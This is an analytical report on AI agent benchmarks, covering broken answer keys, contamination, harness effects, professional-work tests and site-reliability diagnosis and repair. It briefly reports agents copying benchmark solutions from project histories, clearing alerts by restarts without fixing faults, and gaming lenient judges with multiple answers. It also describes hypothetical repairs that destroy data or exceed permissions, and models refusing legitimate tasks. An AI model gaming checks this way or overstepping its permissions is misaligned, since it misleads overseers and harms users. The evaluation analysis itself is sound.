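An agent can do a task correctly and still fail because the answer key is wrong. Princeton University's leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks have known errors in their grading or instructions. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to cancel a flight that the airline's policy forbids cancelling, so an agent fails if it obeys the policy and may pass if it doesn't.

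The best score on all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench is 58.8%. On the 26 tasks without known errors, which have their own leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, it is 83.1%. The lowest failure rate therefore falls from 41% to 17% without any improvement in the agents. The excluded tasks may also have been harder, which would explain part of the difference. Future AGI's *Tau-Bench Explained* reports that the benchmark's 2026 successor includes more than 75 task corrections.

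Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which an earlier model had not solved consistently. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct programs for not matching details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete programs. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

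### Why 5% broken tasks rule out a claim of 99%

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and nobody knows which. If correct work fails those tasks, a perfect agent scores 95%, so the benchmark can't show that any agent is 99% reliable. More generally, an agent's expected score is (1 − b)r + bq, where b is the share of broken tasks, r is the agent's success rate on the sound tasks and q is its pass rate on the broken ones. The table shows the two extremes for b = 5%.

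| Success rate on sound tasks | Score if broken tasks always fail | Score if broken tasks always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 99.1% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100.0% |

If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a score of 95% could come from a perfect agent or from one that fails more than one in 20 of the sound tasks. Testers can't correct the score unless they know whether the broken tasks reject correct work or accept incorrect work. If they reject correct work, a score of 99% is a warning sign, because even a perfect agent could reach it only by matching the wrong answers on at least four-fifths of the broken tasks. That suggests the agent had seen the answer key.

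Running each task more often doesn't fix this either. If a task's answer key is wrong, correct work fails every time, so the task looks like one the agent can never do. To support a claim of 99% reliability, the share of broken tasks has to be well below 1%, which for EnterpriseOps-Gym means far fewer than 12 of its 1,150 tasks.

Testers can inspect every failure by hand and remove the broken tasks. But if they inspect only failures, they will miss the tasks that accept bad work, and the corrected score will be too high. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this limitation because it covered only tasks that a model had trouble solving.

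### Leaked tasks and private test sets

A benchmark's scores rise when its tasks and solutions leak into the public text and code that models are trained on. A model that has memorised an answer may be unable to do similar work at a company whose records were not in its training data. OpenAI gave such contamination as one reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-Bench Pro's scores are suspicious for the same reason. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the faulty tests were lenient, which would explain part of this. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

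Answers can leak through the harness too. In December 2025, Princeton removed all the results for one harness from its older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the harness's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps the tasks in AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of long business projects, private to make it harder for developers to game the scores. But outsiders can't look for errors in tasks they can't see, and the errors in τ-bench and SWE-Bench Pro were found partly because anybody could read the tasks. A sensible compromise is to publish a sample for inspection and keep the rest private, much as OpenAI did with GDPval, although an error-free sample doesn't guarantee that the private tasks are equally sound.

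### How the harness changes the score

The same model can score quite differently in different harnesses. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 78.2% in a harness from the benchmark's developers. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in the developers' harness, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

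Changing a model's instructions can improve its results. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and check them before submitting, the share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate against experts rose by five percentage points.

More elaborate harnesses don't always raise scores. On customer service tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym, adding a separate planning stage raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 16.7% to 27.4%. When the researchers also split each task among several agents, the score fell to 16.2%, probably because later steps depended on the exact results of earlier ones.

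Small rules can also matter. Artificial Analysis's version of the legal benchmark treats a document with a slightly wrong filename as missing, but Harvey's own version doesn't. This rule makes sense if another program has to find the file, but a lawyer would probably just open it. The top three models on EnterpriseOps-Gym are only one percentage point apart, so a different harness could easily change their order.

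## Scores on office, legal, financial and consulting work

In late 2026 the best agents passed more than 80% of the tasks on one test of banking, consulting and legal work, but only about 11% of attempts on a test of tax work. Experienced professionals helped write both tests. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what the agent had to produce, where it had to look for information and how much it could get wrong and still pass.

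### Short answers from a large set of files

The high scores come from APEX-Agents, a test by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write training data and tests for AI developers. To build it, teams of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers spent five to ten days acting out a client project and producing its emails, spreadsheets and slide decks (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). The 33 projects contain an average of 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by using those files. Other experts tried 96 of the tasks and took an average of 1.37 hours per task.

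In one of the shorter tasks, the agent has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio. It must find the share price implied by a valuation model, look up diluted earnings per share in accounts with a particular date, divide the price by the earnings and round to two decimal places. Of the 480 tasks, 422 need only a written reply, and the rest require a spreadsheet, document or presentation. Each task has about four criteria on average, and an agent passes only if an AI judge finds that it met all of them.

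At the launch in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, passing 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt. It passed 13.4% of tasks on all eight attempts, so more than half of its successes came from tasks it completed every time. In about 40% of its runs, it met none of the criteria. By late October, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 82.4%, with a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points.

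Agents improved a great deal over those nine months, but the two scores come from different versions of the test. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, cut the test to 240 tasks and rewrote those with more than one defensible answer, which raised scores overall. They also changed the judge, which had accepted any reply containing the right answer, even when a model gave several answers to a question that had only one. The new judge gives no credit for a criterion answered this way, which lowered some older models' scores by more than 20 percentage points. It also wrongly rejects correct answers 8.0% of the time, compared with 5.3% for a simpler judge, so the test is too imprecise to support a claim of 99% reliability.

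Models were less consistent than the headline scores suggest. When the new version came out in September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest single-attempt score, at 68.6%. GPT-6 Astra did best over four attempts, but completed only 56.3% of tasks all four times.

Scores also differ by profession. In November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed top scores of 95.3% in consulting, 86.9% in investment banking and 76.7% in law, without stating which measure it used. Mercor has published the tasks and sells more than 50,000 others written by the same network of experts. Models trained on similar tasks may have improved more at this style of task than at banking or law in general.

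Other versions of the test give different results. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* in late November, at 59.1%. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran the tasks in its own harness and warns against comparing its scores with Mercor's, because Mercor sets models to their maximum reasoning effort and uses a newer version of the tools.

### Whole projects for a client

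*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, including jewellery designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

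When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The most common fault was poor quality, which affected 45.6% of failed projects. Incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early, was also common. The record in the first half of 2026 was 4.17%. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 15.8% to anywhere between about 12% and 21%, but it can't explain the rise from 2.5%. Fable 5 has had two successors since then, so the figure is probably out of date.

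Some of the rise came from giving agents more help. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety raised the budget per project from the original $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. The actual cost was lower because many projects used less than the full budget, but a client would also have had to pay someone to identify the one result in six that was acceptable.

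Checking the quality of AI systems' work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have missed the 3D model's flaws.

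*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim but covers a wider range of work. Sun, Han and colleagues asked experts in 55 fields to submit projects that had taken them days or weeks. Most tasks require both desktop software and the command line. Programs do most of the grading, and the work must often meet a condition before it can earn any marks. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished part would be.

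When the Agents' Last Exam test launched in June 2026, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness got full marks on 24.0% of the tasks. It got full marks on 38.1% of tasks in the easiest of the three tiers and on none in the hardest, where the best of the other agents got full marks on one of 38. Scores have risen since. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%.

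Sun and colleagues also examined why Claude Opus 4.7 failed in the Claude Code harness. In about three-quarters of the failures, it misunderstood the task or chose the wrong approach, which they attribute mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents often wrote improvised scripts where a professional would have used the standard program. About a third of the public tasks mainly require graphical software, but most agents rarely used it.

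### Requirements scattered across emails and messages

An employee who gets a short request usually knows, or can find out, what the person wants, while an agent has to work it out from the company's files. Salesforce's CRMArena-Pro, a 2025 test of sales and customer service work, gave an early indication of how much missing information affects agents. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request came in a single message, but only about 35% when they had to ask the user for missing details.

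AA-Briefcase makes finding the relevant information much harder. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four multi-week business projects. The projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the files contradict one another. The agent produces documents such as financial models and board presentations. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

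Artificial Analysis has published a sample project, separate from the scored ones, in which the agent investigates a company before a possible deal. The first week includes a market overview. One criterion in Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite* concerns how the product reaches its buyers, and an agent can fail it at any of three points:

1. **Finding the information.** The criterion depends on four files: an interview with an industry expert and three days of Slack messages. An agent that starts writing from the request alone, or stops after the interview, may never see what it needs.
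2. **Keeping the categories separate.** Foodservice and industrial buyers have to appear as two channels. Merging them into "wholesale" would make a tidier chart, but it fails the criterion.
3. **Getting the proportions right.** The overview should show retail grocery at about 70–75% of sales volume. The grader accepts 65–80%.

An agent could make a mistake at any of these points and still produce a plausible chart. A manager who had not read the Slack messages would have little reason to question it.

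On the scored tasks, the stronger models passed about 55% of the criteria that an agent can meet from the request alone, and about 40% of those that need five or more files. Weaker models often missed relevant files or submitted unusable documents. The stronger ones more often completed the work but overlooked a requirement, which is harder for a reviewer to notice.

APEX-Agents 1.1 provides evidence that agents sometimes fail because they don't search for information they need. Bennett and colleagues gave agents emails, spreadsheets and other documents containing the information needed to settle ambiguous points. A banker building a valuation, for example, might need to know whether the firm uses the mean or the median of a set of figures. Agents were told in their instructions that the files could contain such information, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched the project's communications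 in only about 15% of runs. When Kimi K3 did search, its pass rate was about 30 percentage points higher. A company may be able to fix this fairly cheaply with a harness that makes the agent search before it answers, but it would be harder to fix an agent that misread the messages.

By early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with an Elo rating of 1811, compared with 1653 for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. The ratings show that newer models do better work than older ones, but they don't measure how often a newer model meets every criterion. The 3% figure is therefore evidence only about June's models.

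### An employer's own standard

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported results for six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models matched the level of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre.

The models fell short of the standard by varying amounts. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company choosing between them by that index would not have expected the difference. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests they may not be reliable at checking themselves.

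Epoch's study is good evidence about demanding research work at one organisation, but weaker evidence about routine office work, where employers often need correct and timely results more than original ideas. An agent that falls short of a researcher's standard might still be good enough to reconcile invoices.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Typical task | Condition for success | Best score at launch | Later best score |
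|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | One to two hours' work, usually ending in a written reply | Every criterion met | 24.0% | 82.4% (October 2026, revised tasks) |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelance project with a median length of 11.5 hours | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | A project that took an expert days or weeks | Full marks | 24.0% | 38.2% (autumn 2026) |
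| AA-Briefcase | A business document based on hundreds of files | Every criterion met | 3% | Relative ratings only |

The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, at least across projects as varied as those in the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped these projects by how long they had taken a freelancer, agents did no worse on the long ones. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Length could still help explain the differences in scores between benchmarks, since APEX-Agents has both the shortest tasks and the highest scores.

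Scores also depend on what the agent has to produce. In the first version of APEX-Agents, the three leading models scored about five to seven percentage points lower on tasks that required a file than on those that required only a reply. The gap between tests is much larger. On MBABench 2.0, which asks agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, the best result that Snorkel AI lists is 15.8%, for GPT-6 Astra. That is far below the 86.9% that Mercor lists for investment banking, even though financial modelling is a large part of a junior banker's job. Building a model in which every number is right is much harder than finding one number in an existing model.

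Strict grading accounts for another part of the gap. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 earned 63.2% of the available marks on average but got full marks on only 38.2% of tasks. Anyone quoting a score therefore has to name the measure. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* records that Google DeepMind reported 75.8% on a revised version in November 2026, without stating which measure that is. If it is an average of marks, the improvement is from 63.2%, which is much smaller than an improvement from 38.2%.

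Thresholds just below full marks can also be hard to meet. The tax test mentioned at the start of this section, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, has 50 assignments based on 1,789 files. To pass, an agent has to score at least 95% on the rubric and notice problems that the client may have overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the top score, passing 10.8% of attempts. On GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, the best model scored 12%, and scores in finance and law were close to zero.

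Limits on time and money seem to explain few of the failures on these tests. Sun and colleagues stopped each run after five hours, but only 3.8% of runs reached the limit, while even the best agent fell short of full marks on 76% of tasks. In the first version of APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash ran out of steps in 3.2% of its runs. Budgets probably matter more on the Remote Labor Index, where agents can use extra money to revise their work. Cost also matters to buyers. Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task on AA-Briefcase, while the cheapest models cost a few cents and did much worse.

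Safety filters can lower a capable model's score, because a model that refuses a legitimate task fails it. Artificial Analysis lists the leading Claude models on AA-Briefcase with a setting called "Default Fallback", which probably means that another model takes over when a filter blocks the first. If so, the rating reflects both models together, and a company that used only the first might get worse results.

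### Do these tests favour tasks that models fail?

A sceptic could say that these tests produce low scores because their designers want a benchmark that will stay useful for a year or two, and so look for tasks that current models can't do. If so, a score of 3% or 24% reflects how the designers chose their tasks, and a company could be wrong to conclude that agents would fail at most of its own work.

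Low scores may partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response to the results. Those three models later scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the experts had not used, scored 23.0% and 24.0%. Tailoring the tasks to particular models' weaknesses would produce this pattern, but other differences between the models could also explain it. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens (units of text) as Gemini 3 Pro. In Agents' Last Exam, the top tier was designed to contain the hardest projects, so near-zero scores there mean very little on their own.

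But scores were also low on benchmarks whose designers chose tasks for other reasons. The Remote Labor Index uses jobs that freelancers had already done, and Scale Labs describes filtering them for completeness, reproducibility and professional quality. The best agent failed 97.5% of them at launch. The middle tier of Agents' Last Exam is meant to cover all 55 of the benchmark's fields, and the best agent got full marks on 23.6% of that tier. Neither set is a random sample of work, but choosing tasks that models fail can't be the only reason for the low scores.

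The choice of tasks can also make scores too high. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or waiting months to see results, such as tutoring or improving a website's search ranking. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and GDPval to accompany real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that agents could do a whole job. Most such tests also ignore dangerous side effects. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests personal requests, compared seven professional benchmarks and found a safety component in only one.

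*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. It found that AI had mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. But it included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the sample leans towards work that suits the models.

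The objection therefore applies most strongly to reading a score as the share of a profession's work that agents can do. It applies much less to comparisons between models on the same tasks, or to evidence about how agents fail. It also weakens as models improve, because tasks chosen to be too hard for 2025 models may be easy for models from late 2026.

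## Finding the cause of failures in computer systems

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the job of keeping software services running. It often begins with an unexplained alarm, rather than with a request like most office work. An engineer has to find the cause and repair the fault, sometimes while customers can't log in or pay. AI agents have become fairly good at finding causes. In 2026, their best scores on recorded incidents range from about 56% to 89%, depending on the test. People often cite SRE as the hardest case for agents, and that may be true of repairs.

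### Why the work is hard for agents

A large web service consists of many small programs, called microservices, that call one another over a network. Many companies run them on Kubernetes, software that places programs on machines, connects them and restarts them when they crash. When one service fails, those that depend on it often fail too. Symptoms can therefore appear far from their cause, as Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, point out. Engineers look for the original fault, or root cause, in three main kinds of record:

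- logs, the timestamped messages that programs write as they run
- metrics, measurements over time such as memory use or requests per minute
- traces, which follow a single request from service to service and show how long each step took

Alerts based on these records can be very noisy. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) found that, in data from a banking system, a standard check flagged two components as slow in 97–98% of periods when nothing was wrong. When the same flags appeared during an incident, those components were the cause only 7–14% of the time.

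Each company's system is also different and mostly private. A model may have learned a lot about Kubernetes from public text but nothing about why a particular retailer's inventory service depends on an old database.

Wrong actions can be costly, and an agent that deletes a live database may not get a second attempt. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 began with a single faulty software update and cost large US companies an estimated $5.4 billion (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025, *ITBench*). The fix took 79 minutes but recovery took days, according to the conference slides for *ITBench*.

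### ITBench and OpenRCA: the starting point in 2025

Jha and colleagues, from IBM and the University of Illinois, built ITBench to test agents on running systems. Its 42 site reliability engineering (SRE) scenarios are based on incidents in IBM's own products. In a typical scenario, the test software starts a demonstration online shop, introduces a fault such as a memory leak and raises an alert. The agent must identify the cause and then clear the alert.

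The first version of the paper reports that agents resolved 13.8% of site reliability engineering scenarios, while the published version reports 11.4%. Both figures appear in the first version's detailed results, where the best model, GPT-4o, diagnosed 13.8% of scenarios and repaired 11.4%. The summary in that version gave the diagnosis figure, and the conference slides label 11.4% as the repair figure, so 11.4% is the right measure of how often agents resolved an incident.

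ITBench also tests compliance and cost management. The best model succeeded on 25.2% of attempts at 50 compliance scenarios, which involve checking whether systems follow security rules. The cost-management result rose from 0% in the paper's first version to 25.8% in the published version, but the first version had only two such scenarios. The published figure excludes detecting unusual spending, where agents had an F1 score of 0.35. A score of 1 would mean finding every anomaly without a false alarm.

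GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the difficulty of the fault and the records available. It diagnosed 36% of the easy site reliability engineering (SRE) scenarios and 5% of the hard ones. It repaired 2.9% of scenarios without traces.

Agents scored similarly low on Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), which uses recorded data. It contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems and more than 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3% of the failures. These results are a useful starting point, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 2024 models, so the scores are poor evidence about agents in late 2026.

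### ITBench-AA: naming every cause and nothing else

Live tests make it harder to compare agents because the same fault can look different each time. GPT-4o diagnosed one ITBench scenario in six of ten runs and another in one of ten. Jha and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to small changes in the live data. A recorded incident gives every agent the same evidence.

Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes a version of the SRE test with 59 recorded Kubernetes incidents, 19 of them new and unpublished. The agent gets a folder containing alerts, logs, metrics, traces and a map of the system. It has up to 100 turns to submit a list of the components that caused the incident, and it attempts each incident three times.

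The scoring is strict about missing causes and more lenient about extra ones. Suppose an incident has two root causes:

- An agent that names both and nothing else scores 100%.
- An agent that names both and two innocent components scores 50%, because half its list is right.
- An agent that names only one of the two scores zero.

Claude Opus 4.7 led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* at its launch in May with 47%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score at 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. Because the benchmark gives partial credit, a score of 56.2% means that GPT-5.6 Sol found every cause in at least 56.2% of its attempts and submitted a perfect list in at most 56.2%.

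Some of the lost marks may have little bearing on real work. According to Artificial Analysis and IBM's joint announcement, *ITBench-AA* (2026), an agent loses marks if it also names the software that the testers used to create the fault. That software did cause the fault, but few real outages would involve it.

Agents that took more turns weren't more accurate. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per incident, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored only 30%. In long investigations, agents tended to also name components that hadn't caused the failure. But this compares different models, so it can't show whether the extra turns lowered accuracy. GPT-6 Astra later averaged the fewest turns of any model, 12.9, and didn't make the top three.

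A fairer comparison gives the same model more time to reason. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with two OpenAI models. Accuracy rose by two to four percentage points, much less than it did from switching to a stronger model, and each investigation took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

### One incident from alert to root cause

Bi and colleagues ran their tests on RCAtlas, a collection of 90 recorded incidents from eight public datasets, including ITBench and OpenRCA. In one of them, customers of a demonstration online shop start getting errors. The website depends on a cart service, which in turn depends on an inventory service. An investigation can go from the alert to the cause in five steps, with several chances to go wrong:

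1. The website's errors lead to the cart service, whose error rate has jumped from 1.7% to 32.5%. Two specialised agents stopped here and blamed the cart. One followed a built-in procedure that never read the logs. The other looked only at the calls each service received, so it overlooked a service that had stopped receiving any.
2. The cart's logs show that its calls to the inventory service are being refused. The number of these messages has risen from 43 before the fault to 609 during it.
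3. The inventory service reports no errors of its own, which makes it look healthy. But its traffic has fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. Two statistical tools missed this because they look for numbers that rise.
4. The timing fits. The inventory service was answering requests until 01:59:22, and the cart's calls began to fail one second later.
5. The root cause is a Kubernetes setting. It should direct requests to running copies of the inventory service, but it matches none of them. To confirm this, an agent has to compare the setting with the labels on those copies.

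OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna model correctly identified the inventory service as the cause in all three of the simple harnesses that Bi and colleagues tried. One harness gave the model a summary of the evidence and got an answer in a single call. The other two let the model choose which evidence to examine. The specialised agents that identified the cart as the cause used the same model, so the difference came from the software around it.

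Across the collection, and averaged over three mid-tier models, the simple harnesses ranked a true cause first in 65–77% of incidents, compared with 16–53% for five published agents designed for this work. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a specialised product will outperform a general coding agent with access to the company's records.

Stronger models did better still. GPT-6.1 Sol in the Codex harness averaged 87.0%, and reached 88.9% in one run with more reasoning, at a cost of about 26 cents per incident. It was also more consistent than Luna: over three runs, its result changed on 7–8% of incidents, compared with 32–36% for Luna.

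The gap between these scores and the 56.2% on ITBench-AA probably has several causes. On RCAtlas, an agent only has to rank one true cause first, and it gets a set of candidates and a record of the system before the fault. Bi and colleagues also removed traces of the software that created the faults, and rejected 194 of the 542 incidents they checked. In 56 of those rejected, neither an AI model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault. Benchmarks that keep such incidents include questions that can't be answered from the data.

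### Correct answers without enough evidence

An agent can pass RCAtlas by naming the inventory service, even if it never reaches the fifth step. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the agent collected the evidence for its answer. It contains 754 faults of 57 types, recorded in two demonstration systems, a shop with 11 microservices and a train-ticket service with 41. The agent investigates with 12 tools, such as one that fetches a service's logs, and must name both the faulty component and the type of fault.

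For each incident, engineers listed the facts needed to establish the cause and the ways an agent could discover them. GPT-5 gave the right answer in 68% of cases on both systems. But it was right without having collected all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of all cases on the shop, or nearly half of its correct answers there, and in 29.4% of all cases on the ticket service.

In one such case, an agent correctly reported that somebody had added an artificial delay to the shop's product catalogue. It had seen response times jump from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, but it never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait 3 seconds.

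Wang, Yu and colleagues inspected 100 of these investigations by hand and found that in just 5% of them, the agent had found valid evidence the engineers hadn't thought of. In 73%, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In the other 22%, it had guessed from evidence that fitted more than one fault. On OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to the original test, agents identified a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from fault to symptom only 61.5% of the time, according to *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026).

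A good guess about the cause of a failure is useful to an engineer who will check it. It is a much weaker basis for letting an agent make repairs, because the agent may identify the broken service but not the setting to change.

Switching the open-weight model GLM-5.1 from a basic harness to Codex raised the share of ticket-service cases with complete evidence from 38% to 81%, and the share with correct answers from 55% to 67%. With Codex, the agent made about 17 tool calls per case instead of 10, so longer investigations may be worth paying for when somebody needs proof as well as an answer.

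Accuracy also varied with the kind of fault. On the ticket service, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, which were slowdowns where every component appeared healthy. A company could send such incidents straight to its engineers if it could recognise them from the first alert. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Which mistakes ruin an investigation

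A failed investigation often contains several mistakes, and some matter much more than others. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) classified the mistakes in 310 ITBench runs by three models. Failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, contained an average of 2.6 kinds of mistake. Those by GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest, contained 5.3, and early errors often led to later ones.

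Repeating a step was mostly harmless. It occurred in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs, and an engineer might recheck a metric several times to see whether a service is recovering. Failure was much more closely associated with stopping too early or not recognising when the work was finished. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of earlier parts of the investigation in 24% of its runs, while Gemini 3 Flash never did.

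Poor checking was the strongest predictor of failure across the three models. Gemini 3 Flash often found the right signals but accepted its conclusion without confirming it. Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness demand outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before letting an agent finish. They are less clear about how serious the problem is, calling it fatal in one place and recoverable in another. Poor checking also appeared in successful runs, so it makes failure more likely but not certain.

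Better data handling alone probably won't solve these problems. Riddell and colleagues found 16 common kinds of reasoning failure in six open models, even though the models were given ready-made alerts and a map of the system and didn't have to search through raw records.

### What a recorded incident cannot test

Agents in these tests can assume that something has gone wrong, but in real work an alarm may be false. *Causely* (2026), a study of a commercial diagnosis product, included a healthy system as a control. One agent reported an incident that had not happened, while Claude Code and another agent, HolmesGPT, did not. That is too little evidence to estimate how often agents raise false alarms. Tests still need cases with no fault, because an agent that always reports a fault could do well on real incidents and still waste engineers' time when nothing is wrong.

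A recording also limits what an agent can find out. Cloud-OpsBench stores the answers to an average of 599 queries for each shop incident and 1,708 for each ticket-service incident. Any other query returns an error or an empty result. In a live system, an engineer could run a new test, wait to see whether memory use keeps rising, or look at last month's records. Each Cloud-OpsBench case also has a single fault and enough evidence to identify it, while real incidents can involve several faults at once, or missing or contradictory records.

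Most importantly, the agent can't change a recorded system, so it can't make the outage worse by restarting the wrong service or find out whether its proposed repair works. Even a perfect score would therefore be evidence only that an agent can advise an engineer. Live tests such as SREGym, SRE-Marathon and Incident-Arena are needed to judge whether it can make the repair itself.

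## Repairing live computer systems

An agent that has found the cause of an outage still has to fix it without breaking anything else. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) found that its best agent did this in about 64% of attempts on a demanding set of live faults. Agents did much worse at repairing databases. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best automated system safely repaired 17.9% of cases, while human administrators repaired 93.4%.

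### Why repair is harder than diagnosis

While a diagnosis only has to be correct, a repair has to restore service, keep working after a restart, leave data intact and stay within the agent's permissions.

Suppose an online shop keeps running out of database connections, which sets off an alarm. An agent could turn off the alarm in four ways, but each has a drawback. Restarting the shop's programs frees some connections, but the errors return an hour later. Raising the connection limit works only until the next restart, when the old setting comes back. Deleting the queue of waiting orders relieves the database but loses customers' purchases. The agent could also raise the limit on a server that other teams share, which it has no permission to do.

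Older benchmarks mostly checked whether service had returned. AIOpsLab, a 2025 benchmark of 48 problems, passes a repair if every service is running afterwards. Such checks can be easy to pass. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *SREGym* that repeatedly restarting programs clears the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect. AIOpsLab also splits each failure into separate problems for detecting, locating, explaining and repairing it, although an engineer has to do all four in one continuous job.

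### Incident-Arena: two gates for every repair

Fu and colleagues wrote 20 tasks set in three applications: a business management system, an online shop and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. The faults include a database account that has lost a permission and a maintenance job that runs at the wrong time. Twelve tasks contain more than one fault. The agent has an hour, read-only access to logs and metrics, and limited permissions to make changes.

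When the agent stops, customer traffic continues and the grader applies two gates:

- **Outcome gate.** For three minutes, the grader measures how many requests succeed and how quickly, and compares the results with those of the healthy system.
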